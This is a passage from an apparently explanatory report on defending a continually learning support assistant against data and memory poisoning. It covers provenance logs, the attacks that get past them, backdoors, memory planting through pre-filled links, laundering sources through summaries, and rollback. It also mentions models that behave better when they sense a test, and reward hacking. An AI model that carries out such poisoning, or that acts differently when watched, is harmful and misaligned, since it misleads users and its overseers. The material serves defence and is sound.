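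Well-meaning staff are the most likely to abuse the emergency route. If an ordinary correction takes a week and an emergency one takes ten minutes, they will start to describe ordinary corrections as emergencies. Someone who took no part in the decision should review each use the next working day and record whether it was urgent. If most uses were not urgent, the company should shorten the ordinary wait for that kind of data, because the careful checks that make the emergency route safe soon lapse if staff use it every day.

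## Recording where data came from

Most limits on the invented support assistant's data sources depend on records. The company can't cap the ratings from one account, or hold a new account's ratings for a week, unless it stores the account and the arrival time with each rating. When staff discover a false rating, they can use the same records to find everything else that account contributed and every checkpoint trained on its data.

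The company has to create these records when the data arrives. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory systems that record the source, version, sensitivity and time of each entry as they write it, so that staff can later audit the store or roll it back. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a similar conclusion, that developers cannot wait until the system retrieves an entry to add such defences. By then the text may not show where it came from.

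### What to record

Suppose the assistant saves this note from a help page: "Customers can return an item within 14 days." Its record could look like this.

| What to record | Record for the refund note | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Refund help page, version 12 | Find outdated notes when the page changes |
| Author or account | The assistant's note-saving program | Find everything else the same author wrote |
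| Time | 3 March, 09:14, by the company's own clock | Find what arrived during an attack |
| Content hash | A 64-character code computed from the text | Notice a change to the text |
| Transformations | Checkpoint 61 shortened the page's second paragraph | Redo the work if that checkpoint proves faulty |
| Approval | Employee 27, 3 March, 10:02 | Recheck what a careless reviewer approved |
| Uses | Conversations that retrieved the note, and updates that trained on them | Find the affected customers and checkpoints |

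How the data was used takes the most work to record. A false note can affect the weights even though the nightly update trains only on rated conversations. If a note wrongly gives the refund period as 90 days, customers may give five stars to answers that repeat it, and that night's training makes the model more likely to give the wrong period again. Deleting the note the next morning won't undo that training. To trace the damage, the company has to log which notes the assistant retrieved for each conversation, which conversations went into each batch and which checkpoint each batch produced.

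These lists need little storage. At 32 bytes per identifier, the list for a nightly batch of 2,000 ratings takes 64 kilobytes, or about 23 megabytes a year. Each checkpoint should also record the identifier of the checkpoint it started from, because a rating from Monday belongs to only two batches, but every later checkpoint descends from the ones trained on those batches.

Researchers suggested keeping provenance records for training well before agents had memories. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, proposed cryptographic checks on training data, software and models. *Poison Forensics* (2021) traces a wrong answer back to the training items responsible, then uses provenance logs to identify who supplied them.

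### Which check catches an altered entry

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a number in the text from 14 to 90 gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

A digital signature shows which key was used to sign a record. The signer uses a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In this example, the reviewer signs the whole record, which includes the hash of the note but not the note itself.

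An append-only log gets a new line for every signed record, and nobody may edit the old lines. Each line's code also depends on the line before it:

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, rᵢ is the i-th signed record and Lᵢ is the code for that line. Altering record 20,000 therefore changes every code from that line onwards. Each night, the company copies the latest code to a machine that its ordinary administrators can't reach. If someone rewrites an older line, the log will no longer match the copy.

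Suppose an attacker wants the refund note to say 90 days.

| What the attacker does | Hash | Signature | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the text | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Changes the text and its hash | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Also signs again with the reviewer's stolen key | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Also recalculates the whole log | Passes | Passes | Fails only against the outside copy |
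| Deletes the note and its record | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Fails, because the store lacks an entry that the log lists |
| Submits "90 days" as a new version, using the reviewer's account and key | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An attacker who submits a false version through the proper route passes every check. The log then accurately records when the false version arrived and whose account submitted it, but staff need some other reason to suspect it. The log also doesn't protect lines added since the last nightly copy.

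Editors can still make honest changes. If the refund period returns to 30 days, an editor adds a new record that points to the old one, and the assistant uses the latest approved version. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) handles deletions similarly, by adding a marker with the reason and keeping the old log line. It arranges the log as a tree of hashes, which would let a program verify one of 50,000 entries with about 16 hashes instead of recalculating the whole log.

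### What the security agencies recommend

*AI Data Security* (2025) is the main government guidance on these records. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA announced it on 22 May in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

The agencies recommend a signed, append-only database of changes to the data. Whoever revises an item should sign the revision, and lasting changes should become new entries. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. The support assistant would miss a night of learning if one run were aborted. But an attacker who could damage one record every day might stop it from learning at all, so the company needs a quick way to isolate damaged records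 and restore clean copies.

The NSA guidance is less reliable when it treats gradual change as a likely sign of ordinary drift and abrupt change as a likely sign of an attack. The new kettle's launch would cause an abrupt but legitimate change, while an attacker could submit a few false ratings a day for months. Records showing whether the raters had bought a kettle would be better evidence than the speed of the change.

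OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software risks, now includes memory poisoning among the risks for AI agents and recommends provenance tracking (Singh, 2026, *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*).

### Testing data in groups that share a source

Provenance can make the "reject on negative impact" test more practical by letting an operator test many related items together, so that their combined effect is easier to see. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed this for networks of sensors, where an attacker can probably take over some devices but not all of them. Their method has four steps:

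1. Group the untrusted data by a recorded feature, such as the device or account it came from.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without one of the groups.
3. Test both models on trusted examples.
4. If the model without the group does better, drop the group, then move on to the next one.

The number of training runs depends on the number of groups rather than the number of items. For operators without trusted examples, the researchers split each group at random between training and test data, and remove the suspected group from both. In a small simulation, removing a dishonest source from only the training data lowered accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the test data still contained that source's false labels. Removing it from both raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers needed provenance to know which test items to remove.

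The table shows average accuracy in their tests on artificial data with two classes, where guessing would get 50%. Each device supplied 50 items, and the compromised ones sent only poisoned data.

| Compromised devices | Honest data only | No defence | Testing by device | Testing single items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% |
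| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |

Testing by device helped most when the attack was severe. With 10% of devices compromised, it did worse than no defence, probably because wrongly dropping an honest device removes 50 good items at once. But when each device supplied 100 items instead of 50, it stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

In one test, Baracaldo and colleagues needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than with no defence, and about 280 to come close to perfect filtering. They used small classifiers and assumed that attackers couldn't forge the records. They left collusion between sources to later work.

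Most of the support assistant's customers rate only one conversation, so grouping ratings by account would achieve little. The company could instead group accounts by payment card or by the week they were opened. If an attacker opened 50 accounts in one week, grouping by week would put their ratings together. That group would also include honest people who opened accounts to buy the kettle, so the company should hold the group's ratings for review, like any flagged ratings, instead of dropping them.

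### Using dates to limit an attack

If accounts are easy to create, an attacker can submit almost any number of false items. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the attack by time instead of by number of items. They measure its earliness, how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, the time between its first and last poisoned items. The attacker may add or delete any number of items but can't give them dates outside the period of the attack. The support company should therefore record when a rating reaches its own server and when it first saw a web page, rather than rely on a publication date that the page's owner can change.

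The defence, called temporal aggregation, trains a separate model on the data from each period and lets the latest models vote. If 24 monthly models vote and the attack began eight months ago, it can have affected only the newest eight. If 14 of the other 16 choose answer A and two choose B, the attacker can raise B to only ten votes, so A still wins. If all 24 models agree, no attack that began in the last 11 months can have changed the answer.

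The protection is weaker if the models share data. When each model trains on the latest n months, an attack lasting τ months can affect up to τ + n − 1 models. With 12 months of data per model, one month of poisoning could affect 12 of the 24 models.

Wang and Feizi tested this by having models sort 191,939 *HuffPost* headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. They trained a new model each month and tested the vote on the next month's headlines. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, a sizeable share of the predictions was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They calculated this from the votes, without running any attacks. The task was difficult, and even a single model trained on clean data was right only 54% of the time.

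Voting also delays genuine changes. If the refund period changes and the older models agree on the old one, 13 of the 24 models must learn the new period before the answer changes, which would take 13 months with monthly models and 13 days with nightly ones. Old data also suits some subjects better than others. When the researchers trained single models on twelve months of headlines instead of one month, accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, but accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%. The support company could use these votes for stable preferences, such as a clear style of explanation, but not for product news.

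### Scoring stored memories

Forcepoint, a company that sells security products, proposed in 2026 that agents keep similar records for their memories. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, stores each memory with its source, its time of creation, a trust score, a risk score and a field showing whether the user confirmed it. A program calculates the risk score before the memory enters the store. It considers the source's reputation and adds points for warning signs:

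- 30 points for wording that tries to direct future behaviour, such as "from now on"
- 30 points for an unfamiliar contact, company or web domain
- 40 points for contradicting an existing memory
- 20 points for a sensitive subject, such as payment instructions

The system can reject a high-scoring memory, quarantine it or ask the user to confirm it. If the support company treated refunds as a sensitive subject, a false claim of a 90-day refund period would get at least 60 points, but so would a true report that the period had changed. A high score is therefore a better reason to check a memory than to reject it.

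Faizan also published a short demonstration program with simpler rules. It adds 25 points to a memory's score if the user hasn't confirmed the memory and another 25 if the text contains a word such as "support" or "contact", and it refuses to use a memory that scores 50 or more. A support assistant would therefore reject any unconfirmed note that contained the word "support". Faizan describes the program as a concept, not production code, and doesn't report how many attacks the scoring catches or how many legitimate memories it blocks. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* presented memory poisoning as a new technique, although MINJA had demonstrated a version of it in 2025.

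### How summaries lose their sources

Provenance is easy to lose when a model rewrites text. Suppose ten customers claim that the refund period is 90 days, and overnight the assistant condenses the day's conversations into a note: "Customers can return items within 90 days." The assistant is the note's author, and the note's hash, signature and log line are valid, but nothing in the record shows that the claim came from customers.

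*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a summary can remove both the suspicious wording and the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. Coding agents also condense long sessions to free working space, and *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that this process inherently loses provenance. Searching for copied phrases won't reliably recover the source, because harmful influence can survive rewording (*From Agent Traces to Trust*, 2026).

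The usual remedy is to give derived data the trust level of its least trusted input. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies this rule to an agent's own notes and to the output of trusted tools that repeat untrusted text. The software that manages the memory should assign the level, because a model that has read the attacker's text might assign it wrongly.

Ouyang and Hou use a less strict version that ignores inputs with little influence. They number trust levels from 0 for trusted data to 3 for outside data, and calculate the level of a new entry c as

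trust(c) = the largest trust(p) among inputs p with w(p, c) > τ

Here w(p, c) is an estimate from 0 to 1 of how much input p influenced the entry, and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Suppose a note draws on a help page at level 0 and a customer's message at level 3, with estimated influences of 0.9 and 0.4. If τ is 0.3, the note gets level 3. If τ is 0.5, the system ignores the customer's message and treats the note as fully trusted.

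Repeated summaries make the threshold harder to choose. In one test, the estimated influence of an untrusted source started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each further summary. By the fifth summary it was 0.22, so a system with a threshold of 0.3 would have lost track of the source. By default, an entry counts as trusted if no input's estimated influence exceeds the threshold, which is also risky. An operator can change this default, but then more of the harmless notes would count as untrusted.

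The tests of the system used scripted attacks and no live model. Signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, while signatures and lineage together stopped all three. But lineage helps only when the system detects the link between an entry and its source. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports a proof that defences based only on content or lineage can't be fully reliable when attackers can launder text to hide its source. A system therefore has to permanently record the origin of each item when first writing it.

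### What distrusting derived data costs

Applied strictly, the least-trusted-input rule would label nearly everything the support assistant learns as untrusted, because every conversation contains a customer's words. A summary of a thousand true reports about leaking kettles would be no more trusted than the first report.

Singh measured this drawback for a memory that estimates the probability of each possible fact. A report's reliability is the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for its wording, so confident wording can't raise the reliability of an untrusted source. The source score matters because a program that judged wording alone gave confidently worded falsehoods an average reliability of 0.96.

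In simulations, 50 false reports from a low-trust source never overturned a fact that four trusted reports supported. A memory that always accepted the latest report failed every time. For a fact with two possible values, a report with reliability r multiplies the odds of its claim by r/(1 − r). At r = 0.5 this factor is 1, so such reports have no effect, however many arrive. At r = 0.6 it is 1.5, so enough false reports will outweigh the trusted ones.

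When a source's reliability is below 0.5, each of its reports makes the reported claim less likely, which creates a different weakness if a system uses the formula unchanged. Suppose four trusted reports with reliability 0.9 support a true fact. An attacker could make the system reject it by repeating it seven times through a source with reliability 0.2, because 4⁷ is greater than 9⁴. It would be safer to give reports from sources below 0.5 no weight.

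The rule also blocked true corrections. When Singh sent them through a source with reliability 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 88% with few conflicting reports and 21% with many. These tests used artificial data and assumed that the system knew how reliable each source was. The protection also failed completely when false reports arrived through a trusted tool, unless the system traced them to their original source.

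The support company can reduce this drawback by using untrusted notes only for some purposes. For example, an untrusted note could justify the temporary warning about leaks but not a change to a refund. Similarly, Ouyang and Hou let an agent recall untrusted memories but not use them to justify sensitive actions, such as sending money.

People can also raise an entry's trust level. In *PerMIT* (2026), summaries start as untrusted and become trusted when enough independent people or programs with verified identities endorse them. Repeating a claim doesn't count as endorsing it. Attackers can't get an entry trusted on their own if they control fewer identities than the number of endorsements required, but honest endorsers can still approve a false entry by mistake. At the support company, an employee who has phoned several kettle buyers could approve the note about leaks, with a link to the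 evidence. How quickly the assistant adapts would then depend partly on how many notes staff have time to check.

### When accurate records aren't enough

Provenance shows where a claim came from, not whether it is true. An employee may misread the refund policy and sign a record that gives the wrong refund period. The NSA guidance includes the same warning about content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. Someone may also steal the account of a source that has been honest for years. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) lowers an agent's trust score when the agent's entries begin to contradict others. In a test, the score of an agent that turned hostile fell by 72%. But such a score falls only after the source has submitted false data.

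A record can also be wrong when the system creates it. Microsoft (2026) found many real attempts to plant recommendations through web links that fill in a user's message to an AI assistant. In one illustration, a finance executive clicks a "Summarize with AI" button, and a hidden instruction makes the assistant remember one cloud company as the best choice. If the assistant records the user as the author, later checks will confirm that false origin. The record should show whether the user typed the text or a link supplied it, and a click shouldn't count as the user's confirmation of the text.

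Detailed records also conflict with privacy. Article 17 of the EU's data protection law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data in many circumstances, but an append-only log is supposed to keep everything. *SuperLocalMemory* stores feedback and learned patterns in a separate database, which its developers say supports erasure. The support company could likewise keep names and conversations outside the log and put only hashes in it.

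But a plain hash may not hide much. Someone who wants to know what a log line records can hash every combination of account and rating until one matches, and so learn, for example, that account 5512 gave one star. The company should add a long random number to each item before hashing it, store that number with the item and delete both on request. The remaining log line shows that an item existed without revealing what it was. The company will need legal advice on whether this is enough.

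Erasing a rating doesn't remove its effect on the weights. Lineage records show which checkpoints were trained on it, but removing the effect may require replaying the updates without it. Erasure also makes later investigations harder, since an attacker can ask the company to delete the evidence. The company could set a standard period for keeping the links between ratings and accounts. If it deletes them after 90 days, it will hold less personal data, but staff who discover a six-month attack can trace only the last three months of ratings to accounts.

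## Detecting a corrupted update and undoing it

When the company running the hypothetical support assistant finds a false rating, it can use its provenance records to identify which checkpoints were trained on that rating. But some false data looks normal on arrival and passes every check before release, so staff also have to notice when the deployed assistant gets worse. They then have to undo the damage without losing everything the assistant has since learned from honest customers.

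### What to watch after release

None of the warning signs below proves an attack, because a genuine change can produce each of them.

| Warning sign | How an attack could cause it | How a genuine change could cause it | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers to fixed probe questions | False notes or ratings about the subject | A new policy | The policy itself, and the notes behind each new answer |
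| Unusual distance from a reference checkpoint | Many false ratings that push the same way | A product launch | Which subjects changed, and how far a copy trained on checked data moves |
| A sudden shift that traces back to one source | Someone planting a claim | A technician who spots a fault before anyone else | Evidence the source doesn't control, such as calls to random buyers |
| More complaints from users | The assistant giving wrong answers | Late deliveries | Delivery records, and the conversations people complain about |

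Staff should put the probe questions to the live assistant several times a day, because a newly saved memory can spoil an answer that was right a few hours earlier. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents this way, repeating the same probes as their memories grew. Ordinary memories also made agents break rules more often as they accumulated, by amounts that depended on the memory's design. A worse score can therefore occur without an attack.

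If the probes reveal a problem, staff can find the faulty part by combining old and new versions of the model and its memory store. Suppose the assistant starts offering refunds that the company's policy doesn't allow. If the current checkpoint does this with last month's memory store, the weights are at fault. If last month's checkpoint does it with the current store, the fault is in the memory, and retraining the model won't remove it.

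Fixed probe questions are poor at finding backdoors. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger. Even at the highest rate, 500 such prompts would have about a one in four chance of exposing the backdoor.

To interpret a model's distance from a reference checkpoint, the operator needs to know how far training on clean data would have moved it. *Layer of Truth* (2025) trained a control model with 3 billion weights on clean text, using the same schedule as for its poisoned models. The control's scores fell gradually and slightly. The poisoned models did much worse on a test of common sense but improved on a logic test, while the control did not improve. Operators should therefore investigate any large difference from a control, including an improvement.

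A harmful shift can come from a single honest source. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* describes agents that remembered a user's traits, such as impatience or care with money, and let them affect unrelated actions. The effect appeared in all seven frontier models tested. If an agent kept choosing the cheapest option, an operator might suspect a planted note when the cause was an accurate note applied to an unrelated action.

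Complaints often arrive late. If the assistant wrongly promises a customer a 90-day refund period, the customer will be pleased until the company refuses the refund two months later. Early reactions can be favourable, as they were when OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group of users. Attackers can also send false complaints to make the company undo a good update, so staff should read the conversations behind the complaints before they act.

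### Attacks that stay hidden for days

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on language model agents with memory. The colleague describes the work in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation. They followed each agent over a series of interactions, called a trajectory, instead of recording only whether the attack succeeded. The article names four types of attack without defining them formally. In the support assistant, they might look like this:

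- **Chain poisoning:** several notes that each seem harmless combine to justify an improper refund.
- **Policy rewriting:** a note replaces the company's refund rule with a false one.
- **Backdoor triggering:** a note does nothing until a particular customer or phrase appears.
- **Slow drift:** a long series of notes makes the assistant slightly more generous each time.

Checks that looked at one step at a time could miss slow drift and backdoor triggers until their effects appeared in later interactions. Slow drift changes little from one step to the next, and an agent with a backdoor behaves normally until something makes it use the planted note. Some attacks also looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next before they took effect, so an alarm that stops doesn't show that the danger has passed.

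The article gives no success rates for the four types, doesn't name the models and doesn't report how often normal behaviour would set off the same alarms. It therefore supports testing over many interactions but doesn't show how well such testing works. The attacks were also simulated, and the tests in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* suggest that real memory stores may be harder to poison. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, O'Flaherty (2026) reported in November that researchers had demonstrated most of the known attacks and that criminals did not yet use them widely.

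*MemPoison* (2026) covers records that can pass a check when the system saves them because they do harm only in combination or stay dormant until a certain context arises. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests for delayed effects with sequences of up to 60 task sessions. Some of its tests also load the agent's memory with long, harmless conversations before introducing the poison.

If the support company already suspects a note, it can check the note's effect sooner. For a note about refunds for people who mention a certain retailer, staff can mention that retailer in a refund question to a test copy the same day, instead of waiting for a customer to ask.

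#### Finding the memory responsible

Staff also need to know which notes the assistant read before it gave a bad answer. A log of the assistant's tool calls may not show this, because many systems search the memory automatically and insert the results into the model's input. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that such a log can miss a memory poisoning attack entirely, and that recording each retrieval as its own event makes the attack visible.

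A bad answer can come from an ordinary-looking note while a more suspicious one is only a decoy, as in the airline-booking example in *DriftGuard* (2026). To find the cause, staff can remove each retrieved note in turn, rerun the conversation on a test copy and see whether the bad answer disappears. With ten retrieved notes, this takes ten runs.

Removing notes one at a time works if two notes do harm only together, because removing either one fixes the answer. But if either note can do the harm on its own, removing just one changes nothing, so both seem harmless. Staff would then have to remove notes in groups, and ten notes form 1,023 possible groups. It is usually quicker to remove everything from one source at once.

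### Stopping learning automatically

An automatic stop pauses learning when a measurement crosses a set limit. The assistant can keep answering customers from an approved checkpoint, so a brief stop causes little disruption. The stop should pause both the nightly update and the saving of new memory notes, since false notes could otherwise keep spreading while staff investigate.

Suppose each of the four warning signs gives a false alarm on 1% of nights. If they are independent, there will be at least one false alarm on about 4% of nights, or 14 times a year, but two on the same night only about once every five years. The company could therefore pause learning after one alarm until someone checks the next morning, and also restore an older checkpoint if there are two. But a product launch can set off several alarms at once, so false alarms will coincide more often than if they were independent.

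An attacker who can set off alarms can stop the system from adapting. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) shows a worse version of this problem in a defence that writes its own security rules after observing an attack. An outsider can stage a real attack that leads the defence to write a rule blocking both the attack and legitimate work. The rule stays in force even though the attacker never had access to the stored rules. An automatic stop should therefore only pause learning or restore an approved state. A person should test any lasting new rule on ordinary requests before it takes effect.

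### Repairing the assistant

The repair has six steps, and their order matters.

1. **Stop learning.** Pause updates and new memory notes, along with any program that deletes old logs or checkpoints.
2. **Keep the evidence.** Copy the current checkpoint, memory store, ratings and logs to a place that ordinary staff accounts can't change. A rollback could otherwise overwrite them.
3. **Return to a clean state.** Restore a checkpoint and a memory store from before the first bad item arrived.
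4. **Remove the bad items.** Close the write path they came through, so that they can't return.
5. **Replay the rest.** Run the missed updates again in their original order, without the bad items.
6. **Retest.** Check the fault that staff found, the other probe questions and anything the honest updates should have taught.

Suppose 34 accounts start giving five stars whenever the assistant offers a refund outside the policy, and one star when it refuses. Each submits three ratings a day. Their ratings first enter the update on night 10. On day 24, before that night's update, the finance department notices that the company is paying too many refunds. All 14 updates from nights 10 to 23 are suspect, so the company has to re-examine them and about 14,000 new ratings.

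#### Choosing where to return

Staff should find the earliest false rating in the records and return to the checkpoint before it, from night 9. They could also search for the last good checkpoint by asking checkpoints about refunds and halving the range after each test, which takes about five tests for 23 checkpoints. But this search can choose a corrupted checkpoint, because the behaviour may take several nights to become visible. If night 14's checkpoint is the first to fail, night 13's passes although it already includes four poisoned updates. The search can also go wrong if the behaviour comes and goes, as it did in some of the Calgary simulations.

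Undoing a corrupted update requires a checkpoint saved before the corruption. If the model was poisoned by night 10, a company that keeps only its last 14 nightly checkpoints will have no clean one on day 24, because those from nights 10 to 23 are all poisoned. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a month of nightly checkpoints needs around 420 gigabytes. Storing them costs little compared with training. The company should also keep one checkpoint a month for longer, because some planted memories take effect only after weeks or months.

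#### What lineage records save

The 34 accounts supplied 34 × 3 × 14 = 1,428 false ratings. The other 12,572 are honest, but replaying some of them would still reward mistakes. For example, a customer who received an improper refund may sincerely have given five stars. Suppose 5% of the honest ratings, about 629, concern refunds, and a person needs two minutes to check each rating and its conversation.

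| What the company recorded | What staff have to read | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and conversations only | All 14,000 ratings | 467 hours |
| Also accounts and payment cards | The 12,572 ratings left after removing the linked accounts' ratings | 419 hours |
| Also the subject of each conversation and the notes and checkpoint behind each answer | The 629 ratings about refunds | 21 hours |

Most of the saving comes from knowing what the conversations were about and how the answers were produced, rather than who rated them. Three people could finish the reading in a day. If the company had only the ratings and conversations, it would probably discard all 14,000 ratings and lose two weeks of honest feedback.

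The memory store needs the same treatment. If the assistant saves 200 notes a day, it saved 2,800 in those two weeks, and a record of each note's source would let staff find the ones based on conversations about refunds.

#### Replaying what is left

If an update takes an hour, replaying 14 takes 14 hours. Testing the model after each replayed update makes it easier to find the batch responsible if the fault returns. The ratings from day 24, not yet used in any update, should go through the same filter before they join the next batch.

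The result won't be exactly the model the company would have had without the attack. From day 11, customers were rating answers from corrupted checkpoints, and nobody can know how they would have rated answers from a clean one.

Staff may also miss some false ratings. If they find 95% of the 1,428, about 71 remain. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cites earlier work in which retraining from scratch failed because the poisoned data that nobody had identified planted the trigger again.

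Testing suspicious data by itself can also give false reassurance. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it mentioned another name.

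Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can attribute the German to the task, and the German doesn't appear in conversations about other things. The ordinary lists contain the same task without the German, so training has to attribute it to the name. The effect also occurred with reward-hacking examples that came with an instruction to pass the grading program by any means. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

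Judging the flagged ratings by training a shadow copy on them alone is risky. The support company should also train one copy on the flagged ratings mixed with ordinary ratings of similar conversations, train another on the ordinary ratings only, and compare the two copies.

### Removing poison without a rollback

Deleting a false memory note works immediately if staff also delete its copies and any notes based on it. Automatic cleaning is less reliable. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports that a filter that removes notes below a trust threshold can reject every entry if the threshold is too strict and miss subtle attacks if it is too loose.

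Removing a rating's effect from the weights is much harder. With a running average, the operator can simply subtract it. Suppose a delivery estimate has a = 0.1, and on night 10 the reports said 14 days instead of the correct 4. After 13 more updates, the error that remains is

0.1 × 0.9¹³ × 10 ≈ 0.25 days

A language model has no such formula, because each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. Subtracting night 10's change from the weights of night 23 would leave the change's effects on the updates in between.

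#### Unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term too loosely, describes 2025 tests in which Pawelczyk and colleagues gave several unlearning methods only poisoned examples to forget. This should be the easiest case, but the methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour across multiple kinds of attack and model. A model may stop reproducing a poisoned example but still show the behaviour it learned from that example.

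Operators usually have a harder task, because they know only some of the poisoned items. Schoepf and Foster designed a method for this situation, which reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% with the method it built on to 1.41%. A small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the unwanted behaviour has gone, so an operator has to test for that too.

Attackers can also make unlearning slower. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes an attack in which users supply data designed to slow its later removal, then ask the company to remove it. A company that must honour erasure requests could spend a great deal of computing time on a few such requests. For the support assistant, replaying 14 updates is more reliable than unlearning, and probably faster once testing the result is included.

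#### Waiting for clean training to wash it out

Later honest ratings might remove the poison without any repair by the company, but experiments on this have had mixed results. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors seemed to survive further pretraining on clean text, but that simulated safety training weakened them quickly. In two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples sharply reduced the backdoor's success, though not to zero.

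*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for models with up to 8 billion weights. Researchers planted a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Poisoning 2% of the examples meant to teach refusal made the backdoor succeed over 90% of the time. After training on clean preference data with DPO, the models responded much the same with or without the trigger.

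The pretraining backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived clean post-training, even with DPO. Poisoned text of a different design left a much weaker backdoor, so whether a backdoor survives depends on the attack as well as on the later training.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that clean training helps most when it contradicts the planted behaviour. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which opposes a backdoor that makes it comply. Training an agent to run ordinary commands does little to remove a harmful command that appears only with a rare trigger. In the refund case, honest ratings about the kettle would do almost nothing, while high ratings for correctly refused refunds should help. But customers rarely give five stars to a refusal, so the company would have to write those examples itself.

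Even then, a backdoor that tests no longer detect may remain in a weaker form. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes poison that survives defences, poison that survives further training and poison that carries over to other tasks. Testing for only one of these doesn't rule out the others. Clean training is therefore best used in addition to a rollback, or as a last resort when the poison is in a base model that the company can't retrain.

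### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring the checkpoint from night 9 doesn't change copies of the assistant's answers outside the system. Employees may have pasted a false refund rule into a help page, or customers may have posted it on a forum that another company's assistant reads. If nobody corrects the help page, the restored assistant can learn the false rule from it again.

Other agents may also have stored the false information. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a shared store, or a program that summarises a fleet's experience, can spread one poisoned memory to many agents. The paper found no such destructive outbreak in real use. The company should still list every system that reads the assistant's notes and repair them together, because an agent that keeps the false note could write it back into the clean store.

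Models trained on the corrupted assistant's answers need checking too, even if those answers look harmless. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, lists of numbers were enough to pass on a habit of answering in German. This works only if both models start from the same base, which is quite likely within one company. Staff should exclude everything the corrupted checkpoints wrote from later training data, not just the answers that mention refunds.

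A rollback also doesn't reverse what an agent has already done. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), planted memories led assistants to take the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests in which the assistant retrieved them. The support assistant held about 280,000 conversations while the 14 suspect checkpoints were in service. If 5% concerned refunds, staff must search 14,000 conversations for payments and promises that broke the policy. The company may decide to honour those promises, since the customers did nothing wrong. If an agent can send money or delete files, it is safer to delay those actions or require approval for them, because some can't be reversed.

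Finally, a rollback discards what the system learned from honest data, though staff can reduce this loss. If the kettle went on sale on day 15, neither the checkpoint from night 9 nor the restored memory store contains anything about it. Before the rollback, staff can copy the kettle notes they have confirmed, then add them directly to the restored store. Customers then get correct answers about the kettle during the 14 hours it takes to replay the updates.

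## Testing and approving a system that keeps changing

If an outside auditor tests the invented support assistant on 1 March and reports two weeks later, the company will have replaced the tested checkpoint 14 times by then, and the memory store will have gained thousands of entries. Even an auditor who made no mistakes may not know how the assistant behaves when the report comes out.

### Why test results expire

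In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that safety testing depends on freezing the model first. A government institute tests a fixed model and writes a report, which stays accurate as long as people use that same model. If the weights change during use, each update makes the report a little less reliable.

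The post imagines a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Several things could go wrong without an attacker:

- Security researchers discuss software flaws for legitimate reasons, and the assistant learns how to exploit them.
- Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a good reason, so the assistant learns to refuse less.
- The assistant learns to recognise questions that sound like tests and answers them more carefully than others.

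The last would make new tests misleading too. Frequent testing could cause it if the test conversations end up in the training data, so the support company should keep auditors' conversations out of its nightly batches.

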